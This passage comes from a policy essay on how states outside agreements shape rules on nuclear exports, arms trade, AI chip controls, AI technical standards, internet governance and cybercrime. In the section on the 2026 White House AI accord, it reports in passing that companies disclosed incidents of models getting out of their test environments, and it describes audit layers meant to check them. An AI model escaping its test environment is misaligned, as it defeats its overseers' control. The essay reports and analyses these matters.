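In the missile regime, one member changed its own reading of a rule, but the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) went further in 2008 and together rewrote a rule for India, which was outside the group. Supplier states had formed the NSG after India misused imported American and Canadian technology for its first nuclear test in 1974. The group's guidelines let members sell nuclear equipment only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India had never joined that treaty and kept its military sites closed to inspectors.

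The United States wanted nuclear trade with India and drafted an exemption, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted by consensus in Vienna on 6 September 2008 (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The exemption lets members supply India's inspected civilian sites "notwithstanding" the usual rule (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). In return, India restated its moratorium on nuclear testing and promised to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports.

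Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that Austria and Ireland were still holding out against the consensus before the last day, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. President Bush then reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao, the Chinese delegation stayed away, and the chair announced agreement three hours into the meeting. The peace organisation WILPF (2008), which opposed the deal, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments. Austria and Ireland had the same veto in Vienna as the United States and Russia have in Geneva, but could not withstand the pressure to give it up.

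The exemption gave India a small role in later decisions, since the group's chair was to consult India about changes to the guidelines, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). But in 2011 the members tightened their rules on equipment for enriching and reprocessing nuclear fuel, which India's press and opposition parties called a reversal of the exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. India then sought full membership. It joined the other three main export control regimes between 2016 and 2018, but not the NSG. Sood's *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* attributes part of the difficulty to a shift in China's position since 2008.

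India now follows export guidelines that it once had no reason to accept, so the regime covers more of the world's nuclear trade. But its requirements are also weaker, because a state that built nuclear weapons outside the treaty can buy much of what treaty members can. India could not have obtained this access without a powerful member that wanted the trade. Other suppliers gained too, and France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India before the month was over.

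### Joining the Arms Trade Treaty

China joined the Arms Trade Treaty after the United States had renounced it. The treaty forbids a party to export weapons that it knows would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. For other exports, each party must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse the export if that risk is "overriding". Each exporter makes that judgement for itself, so the treaty's effect depends heavily on how parties interpret the text.

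The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and signed that September, while China and Russia abstained. In July 2019 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to become a party, the same procedure it had used for the International Criminal Court. China joined a year later, and the treaty entered into force for it in October 2020.

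China had already influenced the treaty's text from outside. It opposed letting regional organisations such as the EU join, and the final treaty is open only to states. It also argued that the treaty should not cover gifts of weapons. The text lists export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, but not gifts, so whether it covers them remains open to argument.

As a party, China can now press that argument with more authority. It has a vote at the annual conference of the parties, which considers questions of interpretation. Its conduct also counts as practice under the Vienna Convention if the other parties accept it. If China gave armoured vehicles to a neighbour without assessing the risk, and no party objected to this or to similar gifts over many years, the narrow reading would gain support. The United States can attend the conference as a signatory, but its own arms transfers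 do not count as such practice.

Membership also burdens China, which must now explain to the other parties how it applies the rules. Accession gave China an opportunity to influence how the treaty is interpreted, but there is little public evidence that the other parties have adopted a distinctively Chinese reading. How much of the arms trade the treaty covers depends more on the United States, which remains outside it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share of major arms exports in 2020–24 at 43%, and the Chinese share at about 6%.

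### American chip controls

No comparable treaty covers the chips used to train AI models, and the main international rules on them are American export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, then made versions for China that stayed just inside the limits, and a year later BIS (2023) tightened the limits. The controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan has to follow them.

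In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a "diffusion framework" that extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). Close allies could buy chips freely under certain conditions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and Russia remained shut out. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they met strict security standards and quotas. The framework also required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

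The framework came closer than any treaty to a worldwide system for controlling AI computing. It would have made data centre security a condition of access in well over a hundred countries, none of which had agreed to the rules. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would repeal the framework and not enforce it. BIS cited, among other reasons, damage to relations with countries placed in the second tier. Most of the framework never operated, so it provides no evidence of whether buyers would have met its standards or turned to other suppliers.

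Current policy towards China allows some chip sales with tighter checks. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which BIS previously presumed it would refuse. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. That is more than three times the 2023 controls' threshold of 4,800, but below the new ceiling of 21,000.

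An exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, and describe how the buyer will secure the chips and screen its own customers. It must also list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs approval from BIS to pass model weights trained on them to users not named in the licence application. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment.

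Other conditions protect American customers. Sales to China may not delay American orders, and for any given chip, a company may sell China at most half the computing power it has sold at home. If American customers have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers may buy up to 500,000. The laboratory tests only how powerful the chips are, and the rule does not set up inspections in Chinese data centres. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but American law keeps applications confidential, so there is no full public count of approvals.

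Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop this. Data centres and exporters must check whether their customers have owners in restricted countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. It took effect on 19 November, and companies have 90 days to obtain licences or cut off access.

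The best available estimates of export policy's effect are second-hand. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. The firm also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the new rule. The first figure suggests that many chips reached China despite export refusals, and the second that the new rule changed companies' behaviour within weeks. Neither figure shows whether Chinese developers will train less or train at home instead.

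### What partner countries have changed

Since 2023 American chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE have needed licences. In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of chips, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, though the department published few details. G42 had already pulled out of Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

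In the clearest cases, American export policy has become other countries' law. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the machinery for producing advanced chips, restricted exports of it in 2023 after American pressure. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or trans-ship American AI chips. Malaysia gained only modestly from this, since the November 2026 rule still singled it out along with four other countries.

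The Trump administration also tries to spread American technology by making it easier to buy. The American AI Exports Program, which it created in 2025, supports packages of chips, models, security measures and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists new loans, technical volunteers and a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Sina reported that the department had chosen the first 33 packages by mid-November. On 30 November, the department opened applications for help with particular deals.

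Federal help under the AI exports programme is conditional, and the packages must comply with export controls. It is too early to know whether they will spread American security practices, since a package can be on the government's list before anyone has bought it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would have little influence on what buyers do, even if sales were large.

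### What China exports and withholds

Chinese companies have spread AI mostly by giving it away. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, so anyone can download, change and run them. The developers cannot monitor the copies or take them back. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use, but the ban would have been hard to enforce against someone running the model on their own computers. A month later the company released R1 under a standard open licence without that restriction.

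Open weights, whoever publishes them, can therefore undercut any agreement that relies on the supplier to refuse dangerous customers. American companies have released open models too, and the Biden framework did not control published weights. But open models also let poorer countries use AI without asking either great power for permission. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads measure interest better than use, and they do not show that anyone has adopted Chinese views on how to govern AI. The models may carry some Chinese rules abroad, because China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and developers train models to comply, though users can retrain them.

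China attaches more conditions to physical goods. The British defence institute RUSI (2025) describes how China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024 and limited Ukraine's access to magnets for drones. In October 2025 China announced licensing for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. A month later China suspended these rules for a year in a truce with the United States, which suspended a rule extending its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Chinese controls affected American export policy, but there is no similar evidence that they changed how anyone uses AI.

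### Unwritten rules or rivalry

Export terms serve some of the same purposes as international rules. A data centre in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's next chips must check who owns its customers, whatever agreements its government has signed. If it fails to do so, it can lose its supply, whereas a government that ignores the New Delhi Declaration faces almost no penalty. Successive American rules also repeat the same conditions, especially on customer checks, physical security and military users. As more countries write such checks into law, companies may come to regard them as normal.

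But these terms mostly reflect what one government wants from the others, which falls short of a norm. The United States bars Chinese military users from the chips while its own armed forces buy them freely. It tells other countries to reject global governance of AI, yet sets licensing conditions that apply to their data centres. In about four years, its policy has also moved from refusal to a worldwide framework, then to repeal, limited sales and new restrictions. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over how to regulate the sales. A buyer may follow such terms to protect its supply without accepting that they are right, and such compliance would be weak evidence of customary law.

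Both accounts can be true while buyers have no good alternative, since rivalry can explain why Washington imposed the conditions and dependence can explain why others obey them. The effects are likely to last longer in places such as Malaysia and the Netherlands, where officials now have to enforce the controls as domestic law. Elsewhere, the drone market is a discouraging precedent, because Jordan, Iraq and the UAE stopped waiting for American approval as soon as China offered them drones they could use.

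## How technical standards settle what broad commitments require

A technical standard, a published specification for how to build, test or manage something, can outlast an exporter's conditions. Those conditions last only as long as the buyer needs the exporter, but laws, contracts and auditors may keep citing a standard no matter who supplies the product.

Declarations on AI leave a lot for standards to settle. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 gives developers of the most powerful models a strong responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". It does not specify what a test should measure or what counts as a pass. The people who write those details may come from states that endorsed the declaration, such as the United States and China, or states that did not, such as Russia.

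### From a promise to a pass mark

Suppose a group of states promises "robust testing" of AI systems in hospitals. The main international vocabulary for AI, published in 2022, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No laboratory could test every circumstance, so a standards committee has to choose which ones to test. For software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, it might require the software to find at least 90% of cases in tests at three hospitals that supplied no training data.

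The committee must also decide how to apply the pass mark. Suppose the software finds 97% of cases at the first hospital, 95% at the second and 81% at the third. If the hospitals have equal numbers of cases, the average is 91%. The software passes if the standard requires 90% on average, but fails if the standard requires 90% at every hospital. Both versions fit the promise of robust testing. A delegate who gets "on average" into the text makes that promise easier to meet for every manufacturer, including those in the states that made the promise.

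The usual route from a promise to a requirement has five steps, and a state outside the declaration can act at each of them.

| Step | What happens | What an outside state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start work | Offer a method its own companies already use as the first draft |
| Drafting | Experts from member countries write the text | Send experts and supply the editor |
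| Comment and vote | National bodies comment on the draft and vote on it | Demand changes, or vote against and recruit others |
| Publication | The standards body issues the document | Adopt it at home, with or without changes |
| Citation | Laws, contracts or auditors require it | Require it, or a rival document, in its own market |

A published standard is normally voluntary until someone takes the last step.

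### Who votes

The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its working groups cover subjects such as data, trustworthiness and computing methods, and it has produced a standard on managing AI risks, according to *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that SC 42 had published 31 standards by 2024 and was developing 35 more. The same study calls the process too slow for the pace of AI and finds that most members lack deep expertise in the technology.

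Each participating country's national standards body casts one vote in SC 42. The American body is a private organisation and the Chinese one is a government agency. Neither loses its vote when its government refuses to endorse a declaration.

A draft passes its main vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 participating members vote, a result of 22 to 8 fails because 8 is more than a quarter of 30. A great power would therefore need seven allies to stop a draft in that vote, whereas it needs none in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Negative votes count only if they come with technical reasons, so a government that dislikes a standard for political reasons has to find a technical objection, which the drafters may be able to resolve.

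The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, is a UN agency with more than 190 member states. Companies can join it and submit proposals, but when a standard has policy or regulatory implications, governments decide and a single objecting state can prevent approval.

Governments have less formal power in engineering bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which wrote the standards behind Wi-Fi. Individual engineers vote on some IEEE projects, while companies or other organisations vote on others, and approval requires 75% of the votes. Western businesses participate heavily in such bodies, while the ITU gives China a better opportunity, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*.

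### Why trade law matters

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives some voluntary standards legal weight. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim such as protecting health. If the rules follow the standard, WTO judges presume that they are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the WTO, so this agreement binds them regardless of which AI agreements they have refused to join.

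A dispute over sardines tested this duty. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as sardines. Peru, which caught a different species, relied on an international food standard that allowed names such as "Pacific sardines", and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard could count even if the body that set it had not adopted it by consensus, but that the complaining state must prove that the standard would achieve the regulator's aim.

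In 2012 the Appellate Body limited which documents qualify as international standards. Mexico had cited a regional agreement in its challenge to American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. The judges found that the agreement did not come from an international standardising body, because new states could join only by invitation. National bodies from around the world can join SC 42, so it would pass this test much more easily than a group of allied governments.

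In the X-ray example, suppose a member of the declaration requires 90% at every hospital, but the international standard requires it only on average. A state outside the declaration could challenge the stricter rule as a trade barrier, citing the international standard, which its own experts had helped write. The challenge might fail, since the regulator could point to the patients at the third hospital. Some regulators would still copy the international standard to avoid a dispute.

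These rules cover goods, so they apply more clearly to a scanner with AI software than to a chatbot that people use over the internet. They are also harder to enforce than they were at the time of the sardine case. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, but the body cannot hear their appeals.

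### Proposing a standard and getting it used

Counting committee posts and proposals is the easiest way to measure national influence, but the counts need careful interpretation. The United States runs SC 42's secretariat, which organises the committee's meetings and documents. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, under a chair who was then a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei. Secretariats and chairs are supposed to be neutral. Either post gives its holder early information and some control over timing, but no extra vote.

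China has put a good deal of money and staff into proposing technical standards. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) reports that about 870 ISO and IEC committees had Chinese counterparts, where companies and officials could agree on their positions beforehand. China's industry ministry wanted Chinese participants to lead more than 100 international projects in 2021. Companies leading work in important bodies could receive up to one million yuan a year, then about $155,000. Some funding schemes reportedly paid for proposals whether or not a committee adopted them, so a high number of Chinese proposals may partly reflect these payments.

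American influence depends more on companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the decentralised American system is at a disadvantage in ISO compared with the more hierarchical European one. American policy has also hindered these companies. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some held back from technical discussions that included its engineers, for fear of breaking export rules. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in 2020 allowing them to take part.

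China's very large home market was not enough to get its wireless security standard, WAPI, used abroad. In 2003 China planned to require WAPI, an alternative to the security system used with Wi-Fi, in every wireless device sold there. *Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin) describes how the United States and others called the plan a trade barrier and the dispute nearly reached the WTO. China gave way, and in 2006 ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI as an international standard. Wi-Fi became the norm in China too, although WAPI remains mandatory in some places, such as government departments.

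Facial recognition is a less clear case. In 2019 the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* notes that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that the proposals would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, and that China generally seeks standards that match how Chinese products already work. If a city wrote such a standard into a tender, Chinese suppliers might already meet it.

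Western governments, including the EU and its members, organised to oppose Chinese proposals at the ITU, according to *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law*. The later history of the facial recognition drafts is much less well documented. The ITU had approved general requirements for video surveillance about a decade earlier, so it did not object to the subject in principle. But there seems to be no good public count of the governments that later put a Chinese-drafted standard into law or a purchasing contract. Chinese cameras did spread widely, but their price alone may explain that.

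*Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by the American technology think tank ITIF, accepts that the ITU proposals were troubling but argues that domestic laws matter more than standards. This is largely right about abuse, since a police force can misuse cameras whatever specification they meet. But a standard can make abuse easier, for instance by setting a common format for searching several companies' cameras at once.

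Zhu and two colleagues find that committees have grown more sceptical of Chinese proposals, and that China is directing more of its effort to developing countries and open-source software. In a separate briefing, Zhu describes Chinese AI standardisation as led by companies and guided by the state. If developers abroad build on a Chinese open model, its formats and tools may become a standard in practice without a committee vote.

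### National documents that travel

A government can also publish guidance at home and leave others to copy it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. Organisations that use it decide who is responsible for AI risks, identify the risks of each system, measure them and act on the results. Agencies in Singapore and Japan have published tables that match their own guidance to the framework, so a company can use much of the same paperwork in each country. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance or another recognised framework.

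The framework spread easily partly because it has few specific requirements. A hospital could use either version of the X-ray test and still follow it. Foreign users have no vote on changes to it. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A foreign agency that had relied on the framework's treatment of misinformation would have to keep the old text or write its own.

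Chinese standards are much more specific. Chinese standards officials issued "basic security requirements" for public generative AI services in 2024 and turned them into a national standard in 2025. The requirements include a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In one test, the developer samples at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but developers need to satisfy regulators before launching a public service, and the regulators use these tests.

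China has turned "safety testing" into something an official can check. Its 31 categories of risk include discrimination and invasion of privacy, but also content that violates "core socialist values". A model could fail for answering a question about Chinese politics that an American or British evaluator would want it to answer. The United States and Britain endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with China, and all three could honestly report that they test models for safety. There is little evidence so far that other governments have copied China's pass marks, though some could find a ready-made test convenient.

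### The American institute and its allies

After the Bletchley summit, the United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them better. In November 2024 the American institute, part of NIST, hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. China did not belong to the network, whose members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

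The institutes try to make their tests comparable, for example by running the same test in several languages and finding out why the results differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports one researcher's view that the institutes could develop standards faster than SC 42, though others might see them as a less legitimate source. Under the WTO's tuna decision, a network that chooses its members would probably not count as an international standardising body, so its tests would carry weight in trade law only if a more open body adopted them.

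In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new aims included testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. That September it published an evaluation that found the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

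The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American change probably contributed, since members wanted to keep the United States, which has most of the leading developers, in the network. But Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. The network's new name also fits the institutes' earlier work fairly well, so the renaming alone is weak evidence that Washington redirected that work.

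The United States refused to endorse the Paris summit statement in February 2025 but stayed in the network. Its experts could therefore still help decide how to carry out the testing that summit declarations encourage. The other members also benefited, because American officials have access to models that smaller institutes may lack.

American officials gained a larger role at home in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on federal review of powerful models before release. The order allows 30 days for review, cut from 90 in an earlier draft after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Foreign users will mostly receive the same models, so what American reviewers look for may affect them too.

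### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

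The accord has four layers of oversight. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

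A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

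The accord also leaves open who may audit and what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real. One auditor might confirm that a company has a written procedure for stopping a model that breaks out of a test, while another might spend a month trying to make the model break out. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

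The controls could still become a working standard abroad. The six companies make many of the world's most capable models, and a control they apply during training affects every country where they sell the model. A foreign ministry or insurer without its own evaluators might ask to see the American auditor's report. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and a shared document would be easier to copy than six internal ones.

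The companies' minimum standards face several obstacles. The companies have not promised to publish them. No Chinese developer has signed, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI worldwide. The EU already has a rival text, its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed that code in full, so their auditors may follow European expectations as much as American ones.

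The accord is still closer to a proposal than to a standard in use. Its influence abroad will depend on whether the auditors publish criteria that others could apply, and whether NIST, SC 42 or a foreign regulator then cites them. If both happened, an agreement between the American government and six companies would determine much of what "safety testing" in the Bletchley Declaration means in practice, including for endorsers that had no part in writing the agreement.

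### Where standards stop

Military systems fall largely outside this process. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the European standards that support it were not written for weapons. The WTO rules on technical barriers to trade exempt the specifications governments write for their own purchases. Armies mostly use their own testing manuals, and NATO members also have alliance standards, some of them secret.

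Civilian and military standards are not completely separate. Chinese law encourages the armed forces to use suitable civilian standards and promotes converting military standards to civilian use, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards*. Many armies also buy commercial AI models and cameras. A civilian test for image recognition could therefore help an army decide whether to buy the software in a drone.

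Such a test could measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, in rain or at dusk. It could also help with part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because Anthropic's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is partly about error rates. It couldn't settle whether the Pentagon may use a reliable model for mass surveillance, which is a political and legal question. Austria and the United States could also accept the same measured error rate for an autonomous weapon and still disagree about whether the law requires a human to control the strike.

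## How outside states build rival agreements and forums

A state that expects to lose an argument in one forum can reject that forum and sponsor a text in another with different members or a different voting rule. It usually does this because it did not help write the first forum's rules or lacks the votes to change them. If enough governments adopt the new text, the state can cite it against anyone who relies on the first agreement and can ask later negotiators to start from it.

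*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, distinguishes states that move a subject to an existing organisation from states that found a new one. Moving is quicker, because the organisation already has staff and members, but the state has to accept its rules as they are.

A rival forum sometimes replaces the original. After the United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization in 1995, they withdrew from the 1947 trade agreement. Developing countries that wanted to keep treaty access to those markets had to accept the whole new package, including patent rules that many had resisted. In other cases the two forums coexist, and states belong to either or both. A state may also threaten to leave only to win a concession, and then stay. A state's intention is hard to judge at first, because one that only wants a concession benefits from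 appearing ready to leave.

### Who controlled internet names

The domain name system turns names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, a small file at the top of this system, lists every ending, such as .com or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. In principle, whoever controls this file could remove a country's ending from the internet.

From 1998 ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the internet's domain name system under an arrangement with the US Commerce Department. When a registry wanted to change its entry in the root zone, ICANN checked the request, American officials authorised it, nearly always as a formality, and the American company Verisign edited the file. But in 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, after complaints from American religious groups. Other governments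 also had doubts about .xxx, and ICANN did not approve it until 2011.

At a UN summit on the information society, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted governments to take over this oversight together. The United States refused. The compromise, reached in Tunis in November 2005, left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy but make no decisions. The Tunis text also included a line the critics could quote, that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" in international internet governance.

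### The Dubai conference of 2012

In December 2012, the members of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how operators connect and charge for international calls. Russia, with China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others, proposed giving member states equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal within days, after strong opposition.

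The binding text that remained was much milder. It called on states to try to keep networks secure and limit unsolicited bulk messages, and it excluded the content of communications from the regulations. The delegates also attached a non-binding resolution on the internet that repeated the Tunis sentence and invited governments to discuss internet policy within the ITU. Late one night, the chair asked for a show of support and then declared the resolution adopted. Spain complained that delegates had not known they were voting.

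The next evening African states pressed for a clause on every member state's right of access to telecommunications services, which mattered to countries under sanctions. Iran asked for a vote, although the body had promised to proceed by consensus, and the clause passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign.

Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference, including Russia, China and Brazil. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and Kenya were among the 55 that did not. The American delegation argued that a telecommunications treaty should not deal with the internet. It thought governments could use the article on bulk messages to justify inspecting what people sent, and it saw the resolution as a first step towards intergovernmental control.

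Supporters of the treaty could fairly reply that the regulations excluded content and gave the ITU no power over domain names. The United States was also defending an arrangement that privileged it. Its stronger argument was that the Dubai text could be reused later, as the Tunis sentence had already been reused in a new forum for a more ambitious purpose.

The new regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, while the 1988 version still governed their relations with states that had not. The 89 signatures did not change how the internet was managed. Network operators connect through private contracts, engineers write the technical rules in bodies that anyone can join, and nearly every computer looks up domain names through the same root. None of these arrangements depended on the ITU. States could set up a separate root, but their companies would risk losing contact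 with companies elsewhere. Russia came closest to this with a 2019 law requiring a national naming system, mainly as a backup.

### How American authority ended

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. That October the heads of ICANN and the main engineering bodies called for ICANN's functions to become more international. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. The department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, after a Texas court refused to stop the handover.

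ICANN now answers to a community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments. Its board needs a 60% majority to reject the consensus advice of governments. ICANN is still a Californian organisation under American law, but it has shown some independence. When Ukraine asked it in 2022 to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru, it refused, saying it had to remain neutral.

Pressure from Dubai probably contributed to the American decision to give up oversight of ICANN, though it is hard to say how much. Washington had said in 1998 that it meant to withdraw from the naming system, and the Snowden revelations made delay harder to defend. The best evidence of what it feared is the condition it set in 2014, that no government or intergovernmental body take over its role. Giving up a power it rarely used made ITU control less attractive to countries such as Brazil, which disliked American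 oversight more than they liked Russia's alternative. Russia and China therefore failed to replace ICANN.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

Russia had more success with cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001, requires its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. The United States helped write it and joined in 2006. The convention now has about 80 parties, many of them outside Europe.

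Russia was a member of the Council of Europe until 2022 but never joined the convention. It objected above all to Article 32(b), which lets police in one party obtain data stored in another without asking the other's government, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. Russia called this a breach of sovereignty. China also stayed out, and India complained that it had taken no part in the drafting. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the convention can join only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

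In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a new treaty, which Russia had proposed with China as a co-sponsor. The United States and the EU's members voted against the proposal, but chose to join the talks and try to influence them rather than boycott them. In 2021 the Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment that required a two-thirds majority if the negotiators could not agree. This made it harder for the 79 states that had backed Russia's proposal to push a text through alone.

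Russia's 2021 draft listed more than twenty crimes, including extremism and incitement to subversive activities, but the final text has eleven. Most of its core offences, from illegal access to the misuse of hacking tools, closely follow the Budapest articles. The police powers to preserve data, search computers and intercept messages also follow them closely, as does the network of contact points that must answer urgent requests at any hour. The drafters took much of the rest, such as the rules on recovering stolen assets, from the UN's treaties on corruption and organised crime.

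| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
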